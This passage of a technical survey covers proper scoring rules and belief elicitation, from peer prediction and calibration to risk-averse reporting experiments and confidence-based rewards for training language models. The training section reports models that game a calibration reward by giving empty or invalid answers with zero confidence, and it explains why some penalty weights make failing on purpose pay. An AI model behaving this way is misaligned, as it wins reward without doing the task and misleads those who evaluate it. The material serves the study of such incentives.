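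measured against what the best expert really believed. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the method keeps every report within about six percentage points of the expert's belief. With 100,000 rounds, the margin is 0.6 points. An expert may weight future rounds however she likes, as long as she never prefers less influence to more. The proof does assume that she holds fixed beliefs, treats the events as independent, and doesn't plan to react to her rivals' future reports.

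### Learning to be honest

The arguments so far assume that experts work out their best reports. A person or program might instead try different ways of reporting and repeat the ones that pay well. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies when this leads to honest reporting in peer prediction, where nobody checks reports against the truth and each person's payment depends on how her reports compare with someone else's.

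Suppose two people label a series of photographs as showing a cat or not. Each earns 1 point if her label matches her partner's label for the same photograph, and loses 1 point if it matches her partner's label for the previous photograph. The deduction removes any gain from giving the same answer every time. Each person has four basic options: label honestly, reverse every label, always say yes, or always say no.

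If both label honestly, neither can gain by doing anything else, so honesty is an equilibrium. It also pays more than any other equilibrium except the one in which both reverse their labels. This does not show that people who learn by trial and error will come to label honestly. The proof assumes that each person uses one strategy for every photograph, which rules out learning. It also doesn't explain how two people acting separately would arrive at the same equilibrium, when giving uninformative labels is an equilibrium too.

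Low regret doesn't guarantee honesty either. Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment scheme of this kind that uses a fixed number of past rounds, some no-regret algorithms never settle on honest reporting. Two people can ignore the photographs, report a prearranged sequence of labels, and still have no regret.

Convergence does follow for learners that choose among the four options according to the total each would have earned so far. The learner must treat the options symmetrically, never prefer one with a lower total, and almost always choose an option once it is far enough ahead. The chance of choosing anything else must also shrink fast enough as the lead grows that the area under its curve is finite. Feng and colleagues added this last condition in a revision, after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the original theorem. Multiplicative weights with a fixed η qualifies because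 the chance falls exponentially. An algorithm whose chance fell only in proportion to 1/lead could keep choosing other options forever, though more and more rarely.

The pairs of impressions must also be drawn independently of one another from the same distribution. Every combination of impressions must be possible, and each way of agreeing must be more likely than either way of disagreeing. Under these conditions, the two learners settle, with probability one, on both reporting honestly or both reversing their labels. The payments don't reveal which outcome occurred, but an evaluator who knows whether cats are common or rare can tell.

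The proof tracks each strategy's total. "Always yes" gains 1 whenever the partner says yes and loses 1 in the following round, so its total never moves more than 1 from zero. The totals for honest and reversed labels always sum to zero. If one learner leans towards honesty and the other towards reversing, both lose on average and drift back. Once both lean the same way, that choice gains on average, so they make it more often, which increases the gain further.

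Feng and colleagues also ran simulations, but these don't test the theorem because the simulated impressions violated its assumption about agreement. The theorem covers only two possible labels and excludes learners that change their method over time, for example by gradually experimenting less.

An evaluator needs much less from the learner if the evaluator sees the learner's action and the payment doesn't affect σ. Each report q then lowers the learner's expected score by D(σ ‖ q) relative to reporting σ. If the learner's expected regret over T rounds is R, the average of these losses can't exceed R/T. For example, a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds under the Brier score means an average loss of at most 0.01. With two actions, the typical error is then about seven percentage points or less. Low regret is therefore enough to bring the reports close to σ on average, even if the learner doesn't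 understand the scoring rule.

### Random forecasts and calibration

A forecaster with a fixed belief has no reason to choose her report at random. Suppose she believes σ and announces one of several reports, choosing q_k with probability w_k. Her expected score is

Σ w_k S(q_k; σ),

which is less than G(σ) unless every report she might choose is σ itself. If she believes rain has a 70% chance and tosses a coin between reporting 50% and 90%, she expects a Brier score of 0.50 instead of 0.58.

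Yet some forecasters need randomness to guarantee calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. The total error is the sum, over all the probabilities the forecaster has used, of the gap between the number of rainy days that followed each one and the number it implied. If the forecaster's method involves no chance, an adversary who knows the method and controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so the total error over T days is at least T/2.

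Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can escape this by randomizing. According to *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), Foster and Vohra's procedure keeps the total error over T days to the order of T^(2/3), so the average error per day shrinks to zero as T grows. This holds even if the adversary knows the method, as long as he can't foresee the random draws.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far it has rained on three more days than her 40% forecasts implied, and on one fewer than her 50% forecasts implied. She now announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would tend to increase the error at 40% and reduce the error at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the effects on the sum of squared errors almost cancel, so the adversary gains very little from either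 choice. Unless one of her forecasts has no error, she can find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and one of 100% can never be too low.

This is consistent with the argument against randomizing, which concerns a forecaster who has a probability for tomorrow's rain and wants the best expected score. The calibrated forecaster may have no idea whether it will rain, and wants a guarantee that holds for any sequence of weather. A forecaster may therefore have a good calibration record without knowing anything about the weather.

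### U-calibration

People also use forecasts to make decisions, and a forecaster who scores well under one rule can still lead some of them to decide badly. Suppose it rains on half of 100 days. A forecaster says 60% on 90 days, and it rains on 45 of them. On the other ten days she correctly says 0% or 100%, five times each. Her total squared error is 23.4, better than the 25 she would get by saying 50% every day. An umbrella seller makes $45 if he opens on a wet day and loses $55 if he opens on a dry one, so he should open when the chance of rain is above 55%. If he trusts the forecasts, he loses $450 in total on the 60% days and makes $225 on the days of certain rain. He ends up $225 worse off than if he had assumed a 50% chance every day and never opened.

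Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error of a series of forecasts as its largest regret under any proper scoring rule whose scores lie within fixed bounds. Regret is measured against a forecaster who knew the overall frequency of the event and announced it every round. This measure covers every possible user because a user who takes the best action for the stated probability gets the highest average payoff when that probability is the true one, so the payoff is a proper score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the U-calibration error per round goes to zero exactly when every such user's regret per round does.

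Calibrated forecasts always have a low U-calibration error, but forecasts with a low U-calibration error need not be calibrated, and U-calibration is easier to achieve. In 2023, the best procedures known kept ordinary calibration error to the order of T^(2/3), and no procedure could do better than T^0.528. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized procedure whose expected U-calibration error is of the order of T^(1/2), as low as if each user had learned from the weather directly with a good algorithm. One can estimate the error for a given record by checking only users like the umbrella seller, who switch from one action to another at a single threshold, because the worst regret among them is within a factor of two of the worst among all users.

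That shortcut works only for yes-or-no events. With K possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues can still keep each user's expected regret to the order of K√T, but forecasts that are well calibrated for each outcome separately can leave some users with large regret. An evaluator with three or more actions therefore has to check the stated distribution as a whole.

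## Paying people for their reports

A scoring rule that pays in money offers a person a gamble. Unless she reports 50/50, she receives more after one outcome than after the other. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a lower average payment to narrow that gap, and a risk-averse person can narrow it by moving her report towards 50/50. Economists describe such a person with a utility function u, which gives the value she places on each amount of money and rises more slowly as the amount grows.

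### Why a cautious person shades her report

Suppose an evaluator again pays the rescaled Brier score, 1 − (1 − q)² dollars after heads and 1 − q² dollars after tails. If the true chance of heads is p, a person picks the report q that maximizes

p u(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) u(1 − q²).

A slightly higher q raises the payment after heads at the rate 2(1 − q) and lowers the payment after tails at the rate 2q. At her best report, the gain and the loss in expected utility balance. Writing H and T for the two payments, and u′ for the value to her of a little more money, this means

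p(1 − q) u′(H) = (1 − p) q u′(T),

or, in terms of odds,

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(H)/u′(T).

For a risk-neutral person u′ is constant, so q = p. If a risk-averse person reports more than 50%, H is larger than T, so extra money is worth less to her after heads. The last factor is then below one, and her reported odds are lower than the true odds. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens under every smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, and that more risk-averse people report probabilities closer to 50%.

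Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount she receives and her true chance of heads is 80%.

| Reported chance of heads | Payment after heads | Payment after tails | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.840 | 0.904 |
| 74% | $0.93 | $0.45 | $0.836 | 0.907 |
| 60% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.800 | 0.893 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.750 | 0.866 |

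Her best report is about 74%. It costs her less than half a cent on average and narrows the gap between the two payments from 60 cents to 48.

Raising the stake doesn't help this person, because it multiplies all her utilities by the same factor. But larger payments push reports closer to 50/50 for people who become more averse to proportional risks as the sums grow, as Armantier and Treich (2010) show in *Eliciting Beliefs*. They asked subjects for the chances of various results from rolling two ten-sided dice, so that they could compare each report with the true figure. Higher payments made the reports more biased, while hypothetical payments made them less biased but noisier.

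With three or more outcomes, risk aversion makes the whole reported distribution flatter than the true one. Under the logarithmic rule, a person with utility −e^(−x) reports probabilities in proportion to the square roots of the true ones. If the true probabilities are 65%, 30% and 5%, she reports about 51%, 35% and 14%. If the 5% outcome were a harmful action, an evaluator relying on her report would think it nearly three times as common as it is.

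Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also prove that a manager who takes such reports at face value can prefer a plainly worse project. Suppose a project succeeds under the first two of three outcomes. If the same forecaster thinks all three are equally likely, she reports that, and the manager sees a 67% chance of success. If she instead thinks their probabilities are 70%, 0% and 30%, she believes the project has a 70% chance of success, but her report implies only 60%.

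A risk-averse person's report also depends on her other earnings. Suppose Even has shown heads, will win $1 if Odd also shows heads, and thinks the chance of this is 50%. With square-root utility and the payment above, she does best to report 41%, because a good score is worth more to her when she has lost the game. Armantier and Treich's subjects likewise reported lower probabilities for events that would earn them a bonus, and when they could bet on an event, those who bet more also misreported its probability more. Someone who reports on her own mixture has the same motive to misreport whenever one of her actions earns more than another.

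### Probability weighting

If the evaluator knows the person's utility function, she can cancel its effect by paying the amount whose utility equals the score. For the person with square-root utility, she would pay the square of the score. An honest report of 80% would then earn 92 cents after heads and 13 cents after tails, and the person's expected utility would equal the expected score.

Even this may fail, as *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows, because people often treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. In rank-dependent utility, a standard theory of such behavior, a person who has a chance p of the better of two payments gives it a decision weight W(p) instead of p. She therefore maximizes

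W(p) × (score if the likelier outcome follows) + (1 − W(p)) × (score if the other does).

This is the expected score of somebody who believes W(p), so under a strictly proper rule her best report is W(p). With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of the weights, a person whose belief is 80% reports 61% if all the scores are gains and 74% if they are all losses. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a risk-neutral forecaster's best report, but here it can move the report by 13 percentage points.

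By the same estimates, people give a 50% chance of the better payment a weight of only 42%. When all scores are gains, anyone whose true probability lies between about 36% and 64% therefore does best to report exactly 50%, which guarantees the same payment whatever the outcome. An evaluator could not distinguish a player who mixes evenly from one who shows heads 60% of the time.

The evaluator can estimate a person's weights by asking about events with known chances, such as tosses of a biased coin, and then infer a belief of 80% from a report of 61%. The evaluator cannot infer a belief from a report of 50% unless one outcome carries a bonus large enough that it always pays more than the other. The correction also depends on the theory of how people weigh chances. Under a rival model, the person who believes 80% would report about 57%.

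An evaluator who needs only a group's average belief doesn't need to measure each forecaster's risk attitude. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show how to estimate the average from the distribution of risk attitudes in the population, but they assume that every forecaster works out her best report exactly.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, avoids the need to know anyone's utility function. Like the two-spin device, it uses the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. After a report of 80%, the person wins with probability 96% if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't. She can end up with only two amounts, the prize or nothing, so her expected utility is

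u(0) + [u(prize) − u(0)] × (total chance of winning).

The curvature of u no longer matters, so she does best to report honestly. Honest reporting is still best if she weights probabilities, provided that she combines the chance of the event with the chance of the prize before weighting the total.

Paying with a chance at a prize does not stop other winnings from distorting the report. Suppose the prize is $1 and Even, with her square-root utility, again stands to win $1 if Odd shows heads. The prize adds 1 to her utility if she lost the game but only 0.41 if she won, so it matters more to her after a loss. Her best report of the probability of heads falls to 29%, which is further from her true belief than the 41% she would report for a direct payment. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing at random whether to pay for the game or the forecast.

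Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, describe how quickly experimenters adopted the binarized rule after early tests favored it over the quadratic one. They then ask whether it leads people to tell the truth.

### When people see the incentives

A researcher usually can't tell whether a reported belief is false. Danz and colleagues got around this by asking participants for a probability they had just been told. In each of ten rounds, a student at their Pittsburgh laboratory learned the chance that the computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. She then reported the chance that the urn was red, for a possible prize of $8.

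The researchers told everybody that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. In the table, a false report is any report that differs from the stated chance.

| What participants knew about the payment | False reports overall | When the chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
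| The same, with a calculator for the total chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Results after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Results after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% |

Full information about the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of the participants who saw the exact chances reported correctly in every round, compared with half of those who knew only that accuracy paid best. False reports in the full-information group missed by 17 percentage points on average. When the stated chance was not 50%, this group moved towards 50% in 28% of its reports and towards the nearer extreme in 17%.

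The rule's arithmetic makes this easy to understand. When the true chance is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the total chance of winning from 84% to 83%, which costs 8 cents on average. But if the less likely outcome occurs, it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%. One participant explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. The rule is designed to make risk aversion irrelevant, and measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported. The calculator reduced false reports, so some participants had probably failed to combine the two stages of the gamble, but many remained.

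Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without a forecasting task. They offered 162 people a menu of paired lottery tickets, one red and one blue, with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule, and told them the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% or 30%. Most people did not choose the pair with the highest total chance of winning. At 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the middle. This test is harder than the forecasting task because nobody told these people that one choice was best, but it shows that the incentives alone don't lead most people to the honest report.

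The bias can change a study's conclusions. Niederle and Vesterlund found in 2007 that men were more confident than women of winning a contest at adding numbers, and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with the binarized rule. When participants didn't see the numerical incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar scores did. When they did see them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the centre.

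Danz and colleagues conclude that a rule should be incentive compatible in behavior as well as in theory. They propose two minimum conditions: learning about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people should pick the supposedly best option when shown only the incentives. The binarized rule failed both. The quadratic rule failed the first. When the stated chance was not 50%, 39% of reports were false among people who saw the incentives, compared with 26% among those who didn't.

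Hiding the numbers may be the best available choice for a single question. The honest reports from the group that knew least are not evidence that the payment worked, because those participants took the experimenters' word that honesty paid, and only one of the 60 asked for the details afterwards. An evaluator who scores the same people for many rounds can't rely on this trust for long if those people see their results. In the group that received feedback, false reports reached the full-information level within four rounds.

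Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions. An evaluator who needs to know only whether a player shows heads more than 30% of the time can ask just that, and pay much less for a wrong answer than for a right one. The answer won't distinguish 55% from 60%, but a precise question may not do so reliably either if many people shift their reports toward 50%.

### Players and observers of the same games

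Most of this evidence concerns events with known chances. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) tested forecasts of what people did in a game. They used records from an experiment that Nyarko and Schotter published in 2002. Pairs of players repeatedly played a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose Green 40% of the time and Red 60%. Those players had also forecast their opponents' next moves and were paid for the forecasts under the quadratic rule.

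Palfrey and Wang recruited 48 Princeton students as observers. After playing the game for ten rounds themselves, the observers watched the first five rounds of an earlier pair's play and then forecast one player's choice in each of the next five. They did this for seven pairs. A third of the observers earned a quadratic score, a third a logarithmic score and a third a linear score. All forecasts had to lie between 10% and 90%, because a logarithmic score has no lower limit.

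| Forecasters | Average distance from 50% | Correlation with actual play | Rise in actual frequency per 10-point rise in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers, quadratic rule | 16 points | 0.135 | 3.0 points |
| Observers, logarithmic rule | 10 points | 0.085 | 3.1 points |
| Observers, linear rule | 19 points | −0.085 | −1.7 points |
| Players, quadratic rule | 24 points | 0.022 | 0.3 points |

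Perfectly calibrated forecasts would show a rise of 10 points in the last column. Only the observers under the two strictly proper rules had a statistically detectable ability to forecast play. That ability was modest, and the evidence for it was fairly weak under the logarithmic rule. Even these observers were wrong on average about the column players, giving them a 46% to 48% chance of choosing Green when they chose it 56% of the time.

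The linear rule pushed people towards the extremes, as the theory predicts. A third of the forecasts under it were at the limits of 10% or 90%, compared with a fifth under the quadratic rule and 2.5% under the logarithmic rule. But a risk-neutral forecaster under the linear rule would have chosen one of the limits every time, unless she thought both moves equally likely.

It is harder to explain why the two strictly proper rules gave such different results. Palfrey and Wang argue that ordinary risk aversion would distort reports almost equally under both, and they leave the question open. An evaluator should therefore not compare one group's reports under the quadratic rule with another group's reports under the logarithmic rule as if both were plain statements of belief.

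Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller read the data differently. A person with logarithmic utility would report honestly under the linear rule, because her expected utility would equal the expected logarithmic score. The extreme forecasts might then reflect what people believed after overreacting to recent moves, and the strictly proper rules might look better only because risk aversion pulled reports back towards 50%. This pull could explain the narrower spread of reports under those rules. It explains their better tracking of play less easily, because shading doesn't change the order of one person's forecasts.

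The players' forecasts were worse than the observers', and this also has several possible causes. The players' earnings depended on the move they were forecasting, which gave them a reason to hedge. They also came from a different university, read different instructions and could report anything from 0% to 100%. When Palfrey and Wang let another group of observers use the whole range under the quadratic rule, their forecasts were as extreme as the players', though the wider range didn't significantly change how well they tracked play. The comparison supports paying observers instead of players, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the players' stake in the game.

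Palfrey and Wang also let the observers see three others' forecasts and then revise their own. The revised forecasts were closer together but not significantly more accurate, so agreement among observers is weak evidence that they are right.

### Whether asking changes play

Paying a risk-neutral Even for a forecast of Odd's next move gives her no financial reason to change her own move, because her move doesn't affect the forecast's score. If she plays differently when asked for forecasts, she is either hedging or thinking about the game differently. Paying for either the forecast or the move, chosen at random, can prevent hedging, but no payment scheme can keep being asked for a forecast from changing how she thinks. Armantier and Treich note that several experimenters have worried that forecasting an opponent's moves makes players more strategic, even when they have nothing to hedge.

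Some evidence supports the worry. Palfrey and Wang report that Rutström and Wilcox found that asking players for forecasts significantly affected the players' own choices. They also found that the stated forecasts were less accurate than predictions calculated from the moves with simple statistical models of learning.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from another experiment, by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in 2008. Palfrey and Wang cite it as evidence that people use different processes to forecast and to choose a move, so their forecasts and moves can be inconsistent. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite it for the claim that asking for beliefs shifts play towards what a model of belief-based learning predicts. If the first lesson is right, a player's forecast is a poor guide to her next move. The second implies that asking for the forecast makes it a better guide by changing how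 she plays.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller report that about 75% of the moves by Nyarko and Schotter's players were best responses to the players' stated forecasts. The forecasts were therefore quite useful for predicting the forecasters' own moves, even though they had little relation to what the opponents did. An evaluator who wants to predict Even's play might likewise benefit from asking her what she expects Odd to do, even if her forecasts are inaccurate.

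### Predicting one's own later choices

Like the Brier score, the binarized rule rewards a person for playing predictably when she forecasts her own action. Suppose Even reports on her next move for the same $8 prize that Danz and colleagues offered.

| Reported chance of heads | Chance of the prize if she shows heads | Chance of the prize if she shows tails | Average gain from showing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
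| 50% | 75% | 75% | $0 |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | $1.60 |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | $4.80 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | $8.00 |

If she plans to show heads 80% of the time, reporting 70% costs her 8 cents on average. After reporting 80%, she loses $4.80 if she shows tails instead of heads. Her incentive to show heads is therefore 60 times as large as her incentive to avoid a ten-point error in her report. People who overlook or ignore the 8 cents might well respond to the $4.80.

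The same thing can happen over a longer period. Suppose a risk-neutral student says on Monday how likely she is to study on Thursday evening. Studying is worth $6 to her, and the effort will cost her between $0 and $10, with every amount in that range equally likely. Without a payment, she would study 60% of the time. Now an evaluator pays her the rescaled Brier score with a maximum of $1. After a report of q, studying earns her an extra 2q − 1 dollars, so she will study with probability

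(6 + 2q − 1)/10 = 0.5 + 0.2q.

Her best report is 62.5%, the one that proves accurate. If the evaluator doubles the payment, she reports 67% and studies 67% of the time. If the maximum payment is $4, she reports 100% and always studies. The evaluator would find no errors by comparing these reports with her behavior, but only the first is near the 60% that the evaluator wanted to know.

Temptation makes the reports inaccurate as well. Suppose that on Monday the student values an evening's study at $8, but she knows that on Thursday she will act as if it were worth only $6. A high report serves as a commitment, because it increases the amount she loses if she doesn't study. With a maximum payment of $1, she does best to report 87.5%, although she will study only 67.5% of the time. She overstates by the same 20 percentage points however small the payment is. A smaller payment gives her less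 incentive to study, but it also reduces the amount she loses by exaggerating, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly.

A student who doesn't foresee the temptation expects on Monday to act on the $8 value, so she also reports 87.5%. On Thursday she too studies 67.5% of the time. Because both students make the same prediction and behave the same way, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a student had misjudged herself or had used the report to bind herself.

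An unpaid question could tell them apart. If both answered honestly, the student who foresees the temptation would say 60% and the other would say 80%. But the evaluator would have to trust people to be truthful without a reward. Armantier and Treich's results with hypothetical payments are somewhat encouraging because bias fell, but individual answers also became noisier. The evaluator would probably learn more from a large group's average answer than from any one student's.

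## Scoring and testing language models

Developers can train a language model on questions with known answers by rewarding it for each correct answer. But a reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, since a wrong guess is penalized no more than "I don't know". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence in each answer, and they add a scoring rule for that confidence to the reward.

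### A reward for honest confidence

The model writes an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

a point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model expects

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The bracket is smallest when q = p, and it then equals p(1 − p). An honest model therefore expects

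p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true chance.

The squared error alone would not have this effect. It is a proper score, so a model that can choose its answer gains by making the result predictable, just as a scored player of matching pennies gains by always showing heads. Failure is the easiest result to guarantee. A model can write nonsense, state a confidence of zero, and incur no penalty. The point for a correct answer makes this strategy unattractive.

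The combined reward still gives the model less incentive to improve on questions where its confidence is low. Once the model has stated a confidence of q, the reward is 2q higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. At a confidence of 10%, the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under a reward for correctness alone.

### How large the penalty can be

Suppose the developer multiplies the squared error by a weight w. An honest model then expects

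p − wp(1 − p) = (1 − w)p + wp².

If w is greater than 1, this falls at first as p rises from zero. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0, which is more than an honest attempt scores on average when its chance of success is below (w − 1)/w. With a weight of 2, the model scores better on average by failing on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. A developer could make this mistake without choosing a weight, because some versions of the Brier score add the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", which doubles the penalty.

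A logarithmic penalty is worse. If the developer adds ln q after a right answer and ln(1 − q) after a wrong one, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is negative for every chance of success between zero and about 65%.

| Chance that the answer is right | Squared error, weight 1 | Squared error, weight 2 | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
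| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition that covers all three columns. Let b be the bonus for a correct answer, and let L₁(p) and L₀(p) be the penalties for an honest confidence of p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The model expects

bp − pL₁(p) − (1 − p)L₀(p).

As p rises, the expected reward changes at the rate b − [L₁(p) − L₀(p)]. The stated confidence also changes, but under a smooth proper rule, a small change from the honest report has no first-order effect on the expected penalty, so those terms cancel. More accurate answers therefore never lower the expected reward as long as L₁(p) − L₀(p) is at most b for every p.

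For the squared error, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which has a maximum of 1 at p = 0, so a bonus of 1 is exactly enough. For the logarithmic penalty, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. Any rule for which this difference has an upper limit will work if the developer makes the bonus at least as large as that limit.

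### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the remaining text often didn't justify a confident answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on mathematics and general knowledge.

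The main measure was calibration error. Answers were sorted into ten groups by stated confidence, and the error was the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
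| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Squared error only, applied to the confidence and the analysis before it | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

The model trained for correctness alone output a confidence above 90% almost every time. Adding the squared error to the training objective nearly eliminated this overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar datasets, the error halved but was still large. When the model gave several conflicting answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

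The fifth row shows most clearly how a score can distort the behavior it measures. The model in that row had already learned to answer questions, but under a reward for calibration alone it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. In the last row, the researchers applied the same reward only to the part of the output that analysed and stated the confidence, and the model kept its accuracy. This is much like using a stop-gradient to keep a score from changing a program's actions.

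In theory, the logarithmic penalty can cause a collapse. This did not happen on HotpotQA, but it did in a simpler task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The model trained with the squared error predicted correctly in 34.4% of cases and had a calibration error of 0.02. Damani and colleagues think the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions may also have mattered, because they told the model that it could give the invalid answer with zero confidence, a strategy it might not have found by trial and error.

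The training procedure also worked on other models, though not equally well. Compared with training for correctness alone, it reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Part of the improvement came from having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model trained only for correctness improved less when asked to write the analysis, with its error falling from 0.37 to 0.34.

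Some developers reward abstention instead, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The choice that maximizes expected reward then depends only on whether the model's chance of success is above 50%. In the comparison by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error under this reward was 0.31 on HotpotQA.

### Scoring the words for confidence

A language model chooses its words one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use this distribution to train stated confidence directly. After the model answers a question, they read the probability qᵢ that it would write each whole percentage i from 0 to 100 as its confidence. If c records whether the answer was right, the loss is

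Σ qᵢ (c − i/100)².

This is the squared error the model would incur on average if it drew its stated percentage from those probabilities. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ (p − i/100)².

The model can't reduce the first term by changing its confidence. The second term is a weighted average of squared distances from p, so it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to p. A model with a two-thirds chance of being right should always write "67%". If it sometimes writes "60%" and sometimes "74%", it gets a slightly worse score even though its average is right. The training therefore makes the model's choice of percentage a pure strategy, and the model expresses its uncertainty through the percentage it writes.

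Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's error on grade-school mathematics barely changed, from 0.131 before training to 0.130 after.

### Why confidence is not a mixed strategy

A model's stated confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct, which is different from the probability that it will give that answer. A model could state 70% confidence in "Canberra" and still answer "Canberra" every time, so its mixed strategy would be 100% Canberra. Another model could answer "Canberra" in 70% of samples and "Sydney" in 30%, yet state a confidence close to 100% whenever it answers "Canberra".

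Scoring a model's confidence in its answers also creates different incentives from scoring its predictions of its own choices. An answer key fixes what counts as success, so a model trained on the combined reward can make itself more predictable only by becoming more accurate or by giving up the bonus for correct answers. A model that predicts its own choice between heads and tails has no answer key, so it can score better simply by always choosing the same side and predicting that side. The success of confidence training is good evidence that scoring rules can train models to make accurate statements, but not that a developer could use one to elicit the probabilities with which a model chooses without changing them.

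### Reading the odds and sampling them

An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can read its mixed strategy directly if the model replies with a single token. If the reply must be H or T, the probabilities of those two tokens are σ. The evaluator needs to ask the model to report σ only to test whether it can.

These odds depend on both the model and its settings. Most systems rescale the token probabilities by a temperature, as in the softmax formula. If there are two possible actions, one with an 80% chance at temperature 1 has a 94% chance at 0.5 and a 67% chance at 2.

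Reading the odds becomes impractical when the model reasons in words before it chooses. If it writes reasoning z with probability P(z) and then chooses action a with probability P(a | z), its overall strategy is

σ(a) = Σ P(z) P(a | z),

where the sum runs over every line of reasoning it might write. The evaluator has to estimate this by running the model many times in fresh conversations and counting its choices, which is also her only option when a company doesn't disclose the probabilities. Ten runs are too few for precision: if the true odds are 50/50, the count will typically be off by about 16 percentage points.

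The reasoning also works like the private coin in the earlier sections. If a model reasons its way to heads and then reports "heads, 100%", the report is accurate but doesn't show how often the model would have reached tails. To learn σ, the evaluator must get the report before the reasoning starts, or in a separate conversation.

### Can models mix?

A test of stated odds also requires a model that can randomize according to them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this ability in three open and three commercial models. He told each model to choose one letter with probability π and another with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π between 1% and 99%. He used a new conversation for each decision and varied the letters and their order to separate real mixing from habits such as picking whichever letter comes first.

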